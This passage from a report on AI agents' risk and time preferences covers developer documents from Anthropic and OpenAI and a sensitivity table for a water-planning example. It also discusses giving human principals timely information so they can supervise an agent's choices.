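Other people alive now can also suffer, even if every user is happy. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a market full of bold AI agents to Chicago traffic, which sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit, so cautious drivers have to speed to keep up. Buchanan and Foster similarly warn that when many people delegate their choices in the same market, a model's attitude to risk affects how the market allocates resources. An attitude that is harmless in one user's agent may therefore cause trouble when a million agents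 share it.

### What developers say about their defaults

The largest developers publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which replaced an earlier version in January 2026, covers both caution and time. Anthropic considers the risks of too much caution as real as the risks of harm, so it doesn't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. But it urges caution before Claude acts on its own initiative, because Claude often lacks context, can't always check claims, and may be the target of deception. These are reasons to doubt Claude's information, so they would apply to a risk-neutral agent too.

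Anthropic wants Claude to give "appropriate weight" to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to immediate interests. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is close to the test for impatience above. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, avoid paternalism, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It should consider the interests of people other than its principals, though it needn't represent them in a negotiation.

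Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral". Where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, it aims for value judgments that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with. In this report's terms, it hopes for a consensus default without claiming that the default is value-free.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) lists ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, such as controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies this to agents with incomplete instructions, which should fill in the details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit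 the user. That rules out one kind of short-sightedness, where a model keeps people talking at the expense of their later interests.

A principal can learn from these statements which way a model should lean, but not how far. "Appropriate weight" for the long term could mean γ = 0.9 or γ = 0.99, which would give the district different plans. The statements also describe what Anthropic intends, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. A council will learn more about a model's actual attitude to risk from tests like those described earlier.

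### A sensitivity report

A planner can also help its principal choose the settings by showing how they affect its recommendation. The engineer states all four settings, runs the planner, then runs it again with other values and reports where the recommendation changes.

Suppose the council provisionally chooses the settings in the table, and the planner applies the utility curve to the discounted total. Steady is then worth 128, Quick 100 and Gamble 85, so the planner recommends Steady.

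| Setting | Stated value | When the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.95 a year | Quick if γ is below about 0.918 |
| Planning horizon | 20 years | Quick if it is 13 years or shorter |
| Risk attitude | Power utility, b = 0.5 | Gamble if b is above about 0.71 |
| Tie-breaking rule | Earliest delivery | Never, because no plans tie |

Few councillors will have an opinion about b, so the report should turn each threshold into a question. Would the council rather have a sure 225 than an even chance of 600 in the same year? If so, it is cautious enough for Steady to stay ahead of Gamble. Would it rather have 42 litres now than 100 litres in ten years? If so, it is impatient enough to prefer Quick. These choices are hypothetical and have the same weaknesses as lottery questions. But the council only has to say which side of each threshold it falls on, and it can see which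 plan each answer leads to.

The engineer should also change settings in combination. Lowering γ to 0.93 or shortening the horizon to 16 years leaves Steady in first place when done alone, but with both changes Steady falls to 98 and the planner recommends Quick. A report that changed one setting at a time would overstate how robust Steady's lead is.

Some disagreements about settings don't need to be resolved yet. If all three plans begin with the same test drilling, the council can order the drilling now and debate how much weight to give the future while it waits for the results. The report should therefore include the final plan, the decisions that change with the settings, and when each of those decisions is due.

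The council also needs the report early enough to use it. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian after alerting its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before impact. They conclude that last-second approval isn't genuine endorsement, and that people need time and information to supervise a system. A council that first sees the table on the day it signs the contract is in a similar position. Residents should see the table too, because they are also affected. A column showing how much water arrives in each decade would make the interests of later residents harder to overlook.

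A language model may not follow settings the engineer writes into the request, so it is safer to have the model describe the plans and a short program score them. Anyone can then read the four settings in the program.

The council may change its mind after experiencing the results. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an agent could tell the user how likely it was and ask, "Do you still want us to make decisions like these?" The agent should ask the same question when a risky choice turns out well, because asking only after bad outcomes would gradually push users towards caution.
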